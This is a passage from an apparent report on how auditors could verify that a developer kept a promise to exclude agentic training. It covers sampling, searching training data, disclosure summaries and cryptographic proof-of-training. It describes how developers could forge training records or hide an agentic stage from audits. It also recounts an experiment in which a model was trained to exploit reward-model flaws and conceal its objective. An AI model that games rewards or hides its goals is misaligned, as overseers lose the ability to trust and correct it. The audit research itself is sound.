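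Sandbox logs are harder to interpret, because non-agentic training can also use sandboxes heavily. A sandbox is an isolated computer where a model's code can run without damaging anything else. Chang and colleagues used one for single-turn programming problems. The model wrote a complete answer, and the scorer ran the last block of code in it against up to 50 tests. In the first part of this stage, each batch contained 8,192 answers, none of which involved the model acting on anything. Kimi-Dev, a coding model, was also trained with non-agentic RL that used sandboxes. Logs are useful evidence when they show whether the model received a result and then issued another command.

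Developers also run many attempts that never change the weights. To choose questions for their web-search agent, Chang and colleagues started with 36,614 candidates and let the model try each one eight times without tools. They dropped about a quarter of the questions and let the model try each of the rest eight times with tools, which comes to roughly 220,000 attempts. The RL that followed ran for 40 steps with 512 attempts in a batch, or about 20,000 attempts at most. An auditor who counted every tool-using attempt as training would have overestimated the agentic training at least tenfold, so each attempt needs a recorded purpose.

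Stored trajectories link each attempt to an update. For the agentic stages, Chang and colleagues kept the exact tokens the model produced, each attempt's score, and the reason it ended. They treated the tokens rather than the readable transcript as the authoritative record. An auditor should ask for the same records and check that the attempts add up to the totals in the inventory.

The auditor can also replay a recorded attempt in its environment and check whether the same actions produce the same results. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) tests this for small RL systems, together with a chain of cryptographic fingerprints that exposes later changes to the record. The two checks show that nobody altered the record afterwards and that the environment can reproduce it, but not that the logging software recorded the attempt accurately.

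A rougher cross-check is to test the model itself with a form of membership inference. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a released model with its pre-RL checkpoint to judge whether particular prompts were used in the RL training. Training on prompts that the earlier checkpoint already handled well leaves only a weak trace, so a negative result would not show that the company didn't train on the prompts tested.

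### Drawing the sample

Once the list agrees with the other records, the auditor has to choose what to examine closely. An auditor who wants to find at least one violation with confidence c needs the chance of missing them all, (1 − p)ⁿ, to be no higher than 1 − c, where p is again the share of items that break the rule. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the sample size:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

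If a fraction p = 1% of environments contain a violation, the auditor needs 299 draws to have 95% confidence of finding one (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up). If p is 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995 draws, close to the 3,000 documents in the earlier example. When p is small, 3/p is approximately the number of draws needed for 95% confidence.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor notices only 80% of them, the effective rate falls from 1% to 0.8% and the required sample grows from 299 to 373. The formula also assumes a long list. If one of 147 environments breaks the rule, an auditor would have to examine 140 to have a 95% chance of finding it, and might as well examine them all. Sampling becomes necessary for long lists of tasks and attempts.

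The number of tasks an auditor must draw to find a rare kind depends heavily on the sampling method. Avalon-M1 had four environments for industry and infrastructure, which contained 199 of its 2.2 million tasks. An auditor drawing tasks from the combined list would need about 33,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 199. Drawing an environment first and then a task within it, as the developers did in training, reduces the number of draws to 109.

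Stratifying, or dividing the list into groups and sampling each one separately, can save more draws. Suppose a company has 100,000 tasks, of which 100 (0.1%) are agentic. A simple random sample needs about 3,000 draws. According to the settings, 90,000 tasks allow a single turn and give the model no tools. If the settings are right, all 100 agentic tasks are among the other 10,000, where they make up 1%, and 299 draws are enough. If they are all among 2,000 tasks that allow more than ten turns and provide a command line or web access, they make up 5% of that group, and 59 draws are enough. In general, if violations make up a share p of the whole list and all lie in a group that makes up a share s of it, the auditor needs about 3s/p draws.

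This saving depends on the settings being accurate. If inspectors drew another 299 of the 90,000 supposedly simple tasks and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than 900 were mislabeled. A better check is to have a program go through every stored attempt and count how often the model received a result and then acted again. The program can process millions of attempts, and people can read the ones that are hard to classify.

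### A stage of 68 updates

In Rufus-Air, a small amount of agentic RL made a measurable difference. For their first agentic stage, Chang and colleagues started with 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments, one of which was the music service. Each environment had about 35 tools. They removed tasks that neither their model nor a stronger one ever completed, and tasks that their model either always failed or already solved reliably, which left about 2,000. Each update used 48 tasks with 64 attempts at each, or 3,072 attempts, and the team carried forward the checkpoint from update 68. The stage therefore took about 209,000 attempts, and the average task came up less than twice.

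On MCP-Atlas, a test of multi-step work with real tool servers, the model's score rose by 7.8 points to 42.75%. On Tau2-Retail, a test of customer service for a simulated shop, it rose by 9.8 points to 83.8%. The non-agentic scores rose less, by 0.5 points on competition mathematics, 1.4 on following instructions, 2.2 on programming and 3.0 on graduate-level science. Even the science gain may be mostly noise, since the starting checkpoint scored 71.1 in one of the team's evaluations and 73.4 in another. Someone who followed only the reasoning scores would have had no reason to suspect an agentic training stage.

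However, examples of general tool use and coding agents had made up 46% of the samples in the model's earlier supervised fine-tuning, and 34% of the tokens it learned to produce, so the 68 updates improved an existing skill. A model without that preparation might gain less, because it would seldom succeed and so would earn few rewards to learn from, or it might gain more, because it would have more left to learn. The experiment can't settle this, but it does show that a short stage of training can improve a model enough to give its developer a reason to hide that stage.

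An auditor would have trouble finding such a stage by sampling updates from the whole run. If 68 of a developer's 5,000 RL updates were agentic, the auditor would need to inspect 219 random updates for a 95% chance of finding one. If the 68 were consecutive, inspecting every 68th update would guarantee finding one with only 73 inspections, but this guarantee disappears if the developer scatters the agentic tasks through the run. Saved checkpoints could be too far apart to help, since a developer who saves one every 100 updates could fit the entire stage between two of them.

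The later web-search stage was smaller still, at about 20,000 attempts, and came with gains of 3.0 to 5.4 points on three search tests. In a run of 20 million attempts, those 20,000 would make up 0.1%, so an auditor looking for violations present in 1% of attempts would probably miss them. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample from each training stage, and from any stretch of updates with its own settings, however few attempts it contains.

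### Running the environments and reading the attempts

The auditor should start each sampled environment with the settings stored from the training run, then send it prepared inputs, including a deliberately wrong first answer. If the environment returns an error message and accepts another try, the task is not single-turn, even if the inventory lists it that way.

In Amazon's software, one add-on ends an attempt when the model has used up its tool calls, and another can resume a finished conversation with a reply from a simulated user. Either alone could turn a short exchange into a long one while the tasks and the scoring program stayed the same. The default setting in the code is an unreliable guide because developers change it for different purposes. The web-search agent, for instance, could make at most 100 tool calls per attempt in training and 200 in testing.

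The scaffold can also add tools that an environment lacks. In Avalon-M1, one copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, which exchange messages and share files. The scaffold adds these abilities to the environment's own tools, and it also adds a command line and web search where a sandbox is available. A mathematics problem with no tools of its own could therefore become a long exercise in delegation and review. An auditor would miss this if they ran the environment outside the developer's scaffold.

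An auditor can run an environment to see what it allows, but a trained model may find possibilities that neither the auditor nor the builder thought of. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training and still found most of the problems by reading what the model did in them. Every one to three days, they used programs to check between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions for signs such as commands that reached hidden files, downloads from code-hosting sites and suspicious clusters of identical scores. They also reconstructed the model's work in the three best sessions from each environment. They found that 60 environments had given the model some form of the reference answer. In one set of coding tasks, every failed submission returned the names and results of the hidden tests.

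The team was looking for cheating, but the same reading can correct an inventory. After the team removed the solutions from the history of one set of repositories, the model downloaded the original project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. An inventory entry that listed only local files would have misstated what the model could reach. In another environment, a barrier meant to confine the programs the model wrote had never worked, and the scoring software had kept running without it. An auditor could easily have found that barrier in the code and assumed it worked.

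Reading an agent's attempts at a task takes a growing amount of time. A task in one of Halluminate's benchmarks gives the agent 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The company's chief executive told Shao that its environments have to roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training. Automated checks can reduce the number of attempts that need reading, but someone who understands the work still has to judge the difficult cases.

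The chemists' company lists the remaining environment, the laboratory office, for testing only. The auditor cannot confirm this from the code, because a developer can use the same environment for testing and for training. Chang and colleagues tested their model on most agentic tasks with the same software they had used to train it, and Halluminate uses the failures it finds in benchmarks to design new training environments. The auditor has to trace each stored attempt from the office and confirm that no RL update used it. Even then, the company could have saved the successful attempts and trained the model to imitate them. Barber and Denain report that developers do this during mid-training. The breach would then be in the training data, and the inventory would still correctly show zero RL attempts.

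## Searching the training data for examples of agents at work

A developer can train a model to imitate an agent without an environment or a score, using only text that shows an agent at work. The developer can add that text in pretraining, mid-training or supervised fine-tuning. The auditor therefore has to search the training data as well as the inventory.

### How the examples get in

Developers now publish recipes for adding agentic text during mid-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes one that uses 39.4 billion tokens of such text. In an early snapshot of 859,176 trajectories, the agent took more than ten turns in nearly 46% of them and only one turn in 17%. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a similar stage for a model called ROME, which learned from successful runs and corrected failures before any fine-tuning or RL. The skill also seems to survive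 later training. In *Youtu-LLM* (2025), models with agentic mid-training did better on agent tests than models without it, after the same later training.

The examples need not come from a real agent. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) presents a way to turn ordinary text into trajectories, provided the text describes a procedure with several steps. Take a blog post about getting a refund for a cancelled flight. A language model could read it, invent suitable tools (one to look up a booking, another to issue a refund) and write out a trajectory

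T = {s, (u₁, a₁, o₁), …, (uₙ, aₙ, oₙ)},

where s is the opening instructions and, at each turn, u is what the user asks, a is the assistant's reply or tool call, and o is the result. Nobody ran these tools, and the results are fiction. The auditor should count the text as agentic anyway, because a model that trains on it practises choosing each action in light of earlier results. *MidTool* (2026) does much the same with web pages, PDFs and code documents, and discards trajectories whose tool calls and results do not fit together. A developer's list of datasets might describe the product simply as augmented web documents.

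A developer can also get examples by recording an existing agent. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model that the Russian technology company trained from scratch, lists trajectories from the company's own RL runs among the pretraining data. A model can thus be trained on the output of another model's RL, and its developer could still truthfully list no RL environments for it.

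Some coding data is harder to classify. According to *daVinci-Dev* (2026), most earlier work on coding models used isolated exercises, such as locating a fault or editing a file. The paper recommends examples that preserve everything an agent would have seen before each step. Under the working rule, such examples are agentic, while isolated exercises are agentic only if they were cut from a longer trajectory.

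### How much it takes

The AliceAI report shows how small a share of the text such examples can be. Yandex built simulated databases with tools to search and change them, and recorded four attempts at each task, which came to 7 billion tokens. It also generated about 1 billion tokens of trajectories for questions designed to need at least eight searches. General pretraining used 17.5 trillion tokens, so the two collections together equal

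(8 × 10⁹) / (17.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.05%

of that amount. But Yandex did not spread them across general pretraining. It used its trajectories in a final stage of 280 billion tokens for reasoning and agentic interaction, where 8 billion tokens make up about 2.9%. The true share is probably higher, because the company does not give sizes for its rewritten text, its own RL trajectories or its software data. In its experiments, adding tool-use data improved agentic scores after identical fine-tuning, so even a small share can matter.

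An auditor would need to read nearly 6,800 passages of equal length, drawn at random from the whole run, for a 95% chance of seeing one from these two collections. If the auditor sampled the final stage separately, 104 passages from that stage would be enough.

Fine-tuning sets can be far smaller. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on 78 trajectories. These were records of four PhD students working with GPT-5 on software and research tasks, and the students kept trying each task until they had a successful record. The trajectories averaged 42,400 tokens, or about 3.3 million in total. The resulting model scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks such as building a chat program or a board game with a computer opponent.

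The experiment shows that a few good examples can improve an existing agent. It doesn't show what they would do for a model that had never been trained on a trajectory, which is what the chemists' company says it has. GLM-4.5 scored 45.1% before the fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues list it among models designed for agentic work and cite a 90.6% success rate at calling tools, which suggests that its developers had already trained it to use them. A smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air, improved from 17.0% to 34.3%. The 78 example tasks also resembled the test, since both covered software development and research, and the team ran the test in the same command-line program it had used to record the examples. On seven other scores for tool use, coding and science, GLM-4.5's average rose only from about 42% to 46%.

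The number of examples also does not reliably predict their effect. The same starting model scored only 47.8% after training on 10,000 coding trajectories from another collection. After training on 260 trajectories from a third, it scored 29.2%, well below its original score.

If a developer hid 78 examples of agents at work among a million fine-tuning examples, an auditor would need about 38,000 random draws for a 95% chance of finding even one. A program should therefore check every fine-tuning example, which is feasible because fine-tuning sets are much smaller than a pretraining corpus.

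### Ways to search the text

The easiest search is for the format of a trajectory. Yandex, for example, stores each trajectory as a list of messages and gives each message a role, with a separate role for tool output. A template then turns the list into plain text with a prefix for each role. An auditor who has the template can search the whole corpus for the tool prefix and count how often the model acts after receiving a result.

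This search misses trajectories in any other format, such as a terminal session pasted into a web page or an agent's work retold as a story. It also misses a long trajectory that somebody has cut into single questions and answers. Each of those questions repeats the one before it and adds a step, so a program can look for such chains, but it will find none if the developer kept only one piece of each trajectory. The search will also flag some harmless text, such as manuals that explain the template.

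A classifier can find agentic text that lacks the usual markers. People or a large model label some documents as agentic or not, and a smaller model learns from those labels to score the rest. The classifier will tend to miss kinds of agentic text that were missing from the labeled documents, so one trained on examples of coding agents may miss an agent booking hotels. A good test score does not rule this out. Yandex trained two classifiers, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, to find web pages rich in facts. They scored about equally well, but the smaller one rejected many pages that improved the language model when the team added them to its training data.

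The auditor can also compare the corpus with public collections of trajectories, including the three that Xiao and colleagues used for comparison. The usual method splits each text into runs of n consecutive words, called n-grams, and looks for documents that share many of them. This can work even if the developer has removed the format markers. It cannot find private or newly generated trajectories, and it works poorly on reworded text. Developers routinely reword text. Yandex, for example, rewrote some of its mathematical web pages in 19 different formats.

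In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which language models reproduced a text even though the training data contained none of its n-grams. They conclude that developers could get around a disclosure rule that relied on n-gram overlap. Searching by meaning, which ranks documents by their similarity to a query, should be better at finding reworded text, but it will also return more documents that are merely on the same topic.

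Signs of a teacher model, a model whose output another model learns from, are weaker evidence. The teacher's name or favourite phrases may survive in the text. Its developer may have added a watermark, a pattern in word choice that software can detect. Shen and colleagues mention watermarks as a way for companies to check whether competitors have trained on their models' output. But anyone can delete a name, and a watermark helps only if the teacher's developer used one. More importantly, a teacher's output is not necessarily agentic. For example, an agent can write a one-turn solution to a chemistry problem, and the commitment allows training on it.

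If the auditor finds a teacher's traces, they should next examine the scripts and prompts that produced the data, which show whether somebody asked the teacher for solutions or for trajectories. These are probably also the best evidence about rewritten text, because a prompt to invent tools and results is much easier to recognise than the varied documents that result from it. The auditor should request the scripts and prompts for every synthetic dataset.

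### Accidents and the cost of a filter

A developer can also collect agentic text by accident, because people publish agent logs on the web and crawlers pick them up. Something similar has happened with transcripts from a safety experiment. The system card for Claude Opus 4 describes an early snapshot of the model that responded to instructions nobody had given it, about a fictional company called Jones Foods. Anthropic attributed this to about 150,000 published transcripts from the experiment, which had entered the pretraining data without the system prompts that explained the fiction. It thought the number of transcripts had contributed, as had their format, which resembled one it used later in training. Further training removed most, but not all, of the behaviour.

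Those transcripts recorded a safety experiment, not agents using tools, so the case shows how transcripts can enter training data by accident but not how much agentic skill transcripts of tool use would add. Anthropic said it would add canary strings (unique markers that software can recognise) to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can exclude them. This works only if publishers add the markers and developers look for them.

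Removing the other logs would take computing time. Yandex calculated that running its larger classifier over its entire corpus would need more than 200,000 GPU-hours, which would cost more than $400,000 at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. It instead started with filters that needed less computing, then ran the large classifier on only about 5% of the corpus. This cut the cost more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant documents. Yandex was looking for facts rather than agent logs, but the cost depends mainly on the amount of text. Missing 5% of the relevant documents would matter more here, though, because a developer trying to remove agent logs would train on every log the filters missed, while Yandex only lost some useful pages.

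Losing good text may be a bigger drawback of filtering than the computing it requires. Suppose 10 million of the 10 billion documents in a collection contain agent logs, and a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter would remove 9.5 million documents with logs and about 100 million without, and leave 500,000 documents with logs in the data.

Some of the losses from filtering would be hard to avoid, because people also work in steps. In a typical forum thread, a programmer tries a command, posts the error message and tries something else. A strict reading of the commitment would cover a model that learns to imitate this, but filtering out all such threads would remove much of the web's practical advice about software. The company should state in its commitment whether a record of a person's troubleshooting counts as an example of an agent at work.

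An auditor can test a filter by planting known agent logs in a copy of the corpus and counting how many get through. If the real corpus contains logs, the auditor has to judge whether they got there by accident. Stray logs should come with web addresses and collection dates, and the model should have been trained on them about as often as on other pages from the same crawl. A developer could make the model train on the same logs many times by giving certain websites a higher sampling weight, so the auditor needs the sampling weights as well as the files.

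### Four teams and a hidden objective

A 2025 experiment gives some idea of how much seeing the training data helps. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, one group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how the first group had trained it.

The first group invented 52 flaws in reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was giving high scores to any recipe that contained chocolate. The researchers taught a chatbot about the flaws through made-up documents, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and trained it never to admit why it behaved this way. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned to pursue high scores in general.

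The teams had different levels of access to the model and the training data. The three that could examine a representative sample of the data all discovered the objective, while the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed. The key step for the successful teams was finding the small set of documents that described the flaws.

The best team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into units that people can interpret more easily, and needed one researcher and 90 minutes. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search by meaning, with the same query, found the documents equally well. The sparse autoencoder did better when the researchers started from a symptom, such as an omelette recipe that included chocolate. Searching the data with the recipe brought up only more recipes, but some of the units active while the model wrote it concerned flaws in reward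 models. An auditor might use the same approach to trace suspiciously practised tool use back to its source.

This is fairly good news for the chemists' regulator, because an agent log is probably at least as easy to recognise as a document about flawed reward models. But the experiment involved only four teams and one model, and the teams also differed in their access to the model, so the missing data may not fully explain the fourth team's failure. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and notes that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything. The teams could also trust their sample, whereas a developer with something to hide could remove the trajectories before an audit. An auditor therefore also needs proof that the data shown is the data the developer used.

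### What the public gets to see

Most outsiders will never see any of the data and have to rely on what developers publish. In the European Union, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers the provider, the model, the approximate size of the data and its sources: public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else. A final part covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, although providers have another year to publish summaries for older models.

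Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, devised 242 criteria for judging these summaries. They scored transparency, which includes clarity and completeness, separately from usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. In January 2026 they found only five summaries to assess, none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Transparency scores ranged from 33% for Microsoft's Phi-4, whose document did not claim to be an official summary, to 93% for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative.

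The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued the grading. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported mostly C grades for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. Most providers named the web archive Common Crawl without saying which version they had used. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one. Small open projects had earned the best grades, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. These grades come from one research group that is mainly concerned with the rights of people whose work or personal data went into training, so a summary could earn top marks and still be no help in checking the commitment.

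OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest of the form's three size bands. It names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data, lists reasoning and coding among the purposes of such data, and says that OpenAI may train on people's interactions with Codex, its coding agent. The form has no field for disclosing whether any of this material consisted of trajectories, and adding 8 billion tokens of them would not change the size band. The chemists' company, which unlike OpenAI promised to leave out agentic training, could therefore complete the same form honestly without showing its regulator whether it had kept that promise.

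Shen and colleagues argue that even with better questions, disclosure alone cannot assure the quality of training data. To judge whether data is representative, for example, an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset, and current laws require developers to publish only descriptions. They add that the quality of the data alone does not determine the quality of the model, because a developer can give some examples more weight than others during training. This second point matters little for the commitment, which concerns what went into the model rather than how well it turned out. The need for access matters much more, because checking a promise to have left something out requires verifying that the developer has disclosed all its data. Shen and colleagues think this is very difficult unless the checker knows what to test for.

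Shen and colleagues draw a comparison with American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture gave up trying to verify labels by random sampling. Shen and colleagues expect that people who know the facts, such as data workers and vendors, may have to challenge false statements about training data. The EU could make that easier by asking providers how many tokens of multi-step tool use they included in each stage of training. A vendor who had sold trajectories to the chemists' company would then have a specific figure to dispute.

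## Checking that the training records are true

Even if the chemists' company had passed both inspections, with an inventory of single-turn environments and training data free of trajectories, the results would describe only the files it handed over. The company could have trained one model on those files and sold another, or trained the model further on other data. The auditor still has to establish that the model being sold was trained on these files and nothing else.

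### The chain of checkpoints

For an auditor to check the training transcript, it has to cover all training from the initial random weights to the released model and show how the developer got from each saved checkpoint to the next. The auditor can then load a checkpoint, repeat the training that followed, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

The company computes a cryptographic hash of each part of the transcript so that it can't rewrite the transcript unnoticed once the auditor starts asking questions. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If each record includes the hash of the record before it, the last hash commits the company to the whole history. The company can give the auditor that hash on the day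 training ends and the files later.

A company could also invent a training history and hash it. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a valid hash does not show that anyone carried out the computation, so the auditor has to test the links.

The starting weights need a separate rule because, in the simplest forgery, a company declares that its finished weights were the random starting point and that no training took place. The usual remedy is to make the developer generate the starting weights from a short seed with a public random-number generator, so that the auditor can regenerate them. A company that built on another developer's open model cannot do this. The auditor then needs the other developer's training records, and if there are none, cannot rule out earlier agentic training.

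### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

The idea of checking training records by repeating parts of the training comes from disputes over who owns a model. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning", in which the model's owner keeps its checkpoints and a judge repeats a few of the stretches of training between them. The judge accepts a stretch if the new weights are close to the recorded ones. They rarely match exactly, because rounding errors make two runs on the same data drift apart.

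Forgers soon exploited that tolerance. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) divides their methods into two kinds. A forger can invent data or a training algorithm and run it to produce checkpoints, or make up a sequence of checkpoints first and then invent data and an algorithm to fit. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) observes that a successful forgery makes a model appear both to have been trained on certain examples and not to have been. That ambiguity would help a company hide that it had trained on trajectories. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved both the amount of compute proof-of-learning needs at large scale and its vulnerability to forgeries that take little compute.

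An audit also faces a stronger opponent than an ownership dispute does. A developer hiding agentic training has the true records and might pay for a second run to cover up the first, whereas someone who stole a model lacks the original records and wants to spend less than the training cost.

Choi and colleagues designed their 2023 protocol for this opponent. The developer gives the auditor the training data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. It must also compute a seed from the hashes of all the training examples, and use that seed to generate both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one example changes the seed, and therefore the whole training run. The developer therefore cannot adjust the declared data afterwards to fit the model. It also cannot tailor an example to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to fix the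 examples before it knows the weights they will update.

The auditor then runs a cheap test on every segment between checkpoints. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it slightly better than similar text it has not seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, the advantage is

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d),

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. M should jump between the checkpoint before a segment and the one after it. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and in models with up to 1 billion, and testing 1% of the passages was enough to see it. The effect was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training. This is awkward for the commitment, since a developer would probably add trajectories late.

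The auditor also measures how far the weights moved in each segment, then retrains the segments that look odd and a few chosen at random. If Ŵ is the auditor's result and Wᵢ the recorded one, the segment passes when

‖Ŵ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε.

The left side is the gap between the two results as a share of the distance the weights travelled, and ε is the tolerance for rounding. The tests deal with four kinds of forgery:

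| Forgery | What the developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A jump in the weights, and later checkpoints with no trace of the earlier data |
| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints between two real ones to smooth out the jump | The invented checkpoints show no memorisation of their supposed data |
| Subtraction | Trains on less data than it declares | Too many passages without the expected gain |
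| Addition | Trains on undeclared data as well | Retraining the segment |

Undeclared additions to the training data matter most here, and the memorisation test cannot detect them because the auditor does not know which text to test. Retraining revealed the addition when Choi and colleagues added 5% of computer code to a single segment, but they concede that a developer could add a modest amount of data in a few segments without being caught. The 78 trajectories that improved GLM-4.5 might well be few enough to escape detection.

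The protocol's stated overhead, as little as 1.3% of the original computation, excludes this retraining. For each segment, the auditor makes four sets of loss calculations, each on a sample 1% the size of the segment. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the computation needed to train on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so retraining one would have added another 5.6%.

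### Replaying exactly, and more often

Later work has mostly tried to make retraining more exact or to choose better parts of the training run to repeat. The rounding problem arises because computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c). Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently.

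In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.6-billion-parameter model that their company, Gensyn, trained with every sum in a fixed order. Anyone can repeat one step of its pretraining on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple computer and get exactly the same bits as the original cluster, so a checker need not allow for small numerical differences that a forger could exploit. Gensyn published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Repeating the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so the company invites many people to certify individual steps, and the proof covers only the steps they certify. Training this way cost about five times as much as with ordinary optimised software. A frontier developer would be unlikely to accept that for a whole run, but might for a short final stage.

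Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. To make steps repeatable, their design requires the developer to save the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random-number generator, and the positions in the data and the learning-rate schedule. The developer seals all the records before the auditor randomly picks which steps to check, ideally using a public source of randomness that neither side controls.

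An auditor who replays 10 of 200 steps, chosen at random, has a 5% chance of catching a false step if there is only one. The chance of catching at least one is 23% if there are 5 and 41% if there are 10. Xia and colleagues tried to improve on random choice by favouring steps with unusual losses or unusually large or small updates. The gain depends on guessing how the developer cheated. Their method cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of tampering with the learning rate, but made the audit 38% slower for skipped updates, which rarely looked unusual.

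*Training Witnesses* describes a way to monitor every update while replaying only about 1% of them. A program on the trainer's machines takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, and the fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with this method. The method reliably caught added data that the memorisation test missed, but the attacks in that experiment were spread evenly through the run.

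A company could instead carry out an entire agentic stage off the record and enter the resulting weights as the outcome of one ordinary update. Every later update would replay correctly, because training did continue from those weights. An auditor who replays each update with probability 1% would miss a single false one 99% of the time. The auditor should also measure how far the weights moved between saved checkpoints and replay the stretches with the largest changes. The company could avoid a visible jump by spreading the change over 300 false updates, but random replay would then catch at least one of them about 95% of the time. Using both checks makes cheating much harder to hide than using either alone, although a single false update could still escape both if its change were small enough to look ordinary.

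The fingerprinting method also assumes that the trainer cannot alter or imitate the program that takes the fingerprints. The method scrambles the program's code to prevent this. The assumption is less safe for a company with many skilled engineers and a product at stake than for a student submitting results to a leaderboard, for whom it seems fair.

Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle remove the need for such assumptions, because they show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. They are still slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) saves time by proving properties of the finished checkpoint instead of the training process, so it cannot show whether a developer kept a promise about what went into training.

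### Snapshots taken by the chips

All these checks start from records that the developer supplies. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes getting independent evidence from the chips themselves. Software built into each chip would briefly pause the chip at random moments, copy its part of the model's weights to storage, and keep a hash of the copy where the owner could not alter it. The random timing would prevent the owner from swapping in false weights just before a snapshot.

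Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, read the hashes of model weights stored on them, and look for physical tampering. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a transcript of the training that led to exactly those weights. The inspectors could test the transcript on a computer cluster that both sides trusted. Shavit lists the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning among the facts they could learn this way.

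The number of chip samples inspectors need is inversely proportional to the size of the training run. In one of Shavit's examples, a developer owns 100,000 chips and each takes a snapshot about once every ten days. Inspectors would need 771 samples a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month. A stage one hundredth as large would take about 77,000 samples. A short agentic stage could be smaller still, so snapshots are better suited to confirming the main run than to finding a brief addition.

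Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved parts. A chip cannot easily distinguish neural-network training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The system would also need a reliable way to verify transcripts, so the problem of forged records remains.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder

The protections above work best when the training data exists before the run. In RL the model writes much of its own training data, so the developer cannot hash it in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to RL for this reason. Shavit also finds it unclear how to extend advance commitments to RL.

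A developer could try to hide an update that came from forty-step attempts at a command line by looking for harmless questions and answers that would move the weights in nearly the same way, and logging those instead. Choi and colleagues cite methods for constructing such examples in ordinary training, where the seed rule defeats them because the developer must choose its examples before it knows the weights. The rule doesn't give this protection in RL, because the developer sees the weights first.

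The auditor also cannot check the recorded attempts simply by having the checkpoint generate them again. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one large model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the most likely token. Rounding can depend on what else the server is processing, and a tiny difference occasionally changes which token is most likely. In a forty-step attempt, one changed token can change a command, the computer's reply and the rest of the attempt.

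The environments also change. The Avalon-M1 team repaired many of its environments during the run, and a web search in October will not return the results it gave in March. The auditor therefore needs the replies the model received during training. Developers may not have kept them. According to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), they typically discard a model's attempts after the round of updates that used them.

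A final complication is that one checkpoint may generate an attempt that is then used to update a later one. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on computers contributed by volunteers around the world. To avoid waiting, the trainer kept updating the model while the volunteers' machines were still generating attempts with older weights.

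### What an RL log should contain

To make an RL run checkable, the developer should keep the following for each update:

- the prompt for each attempt, with the version and settings of its environment
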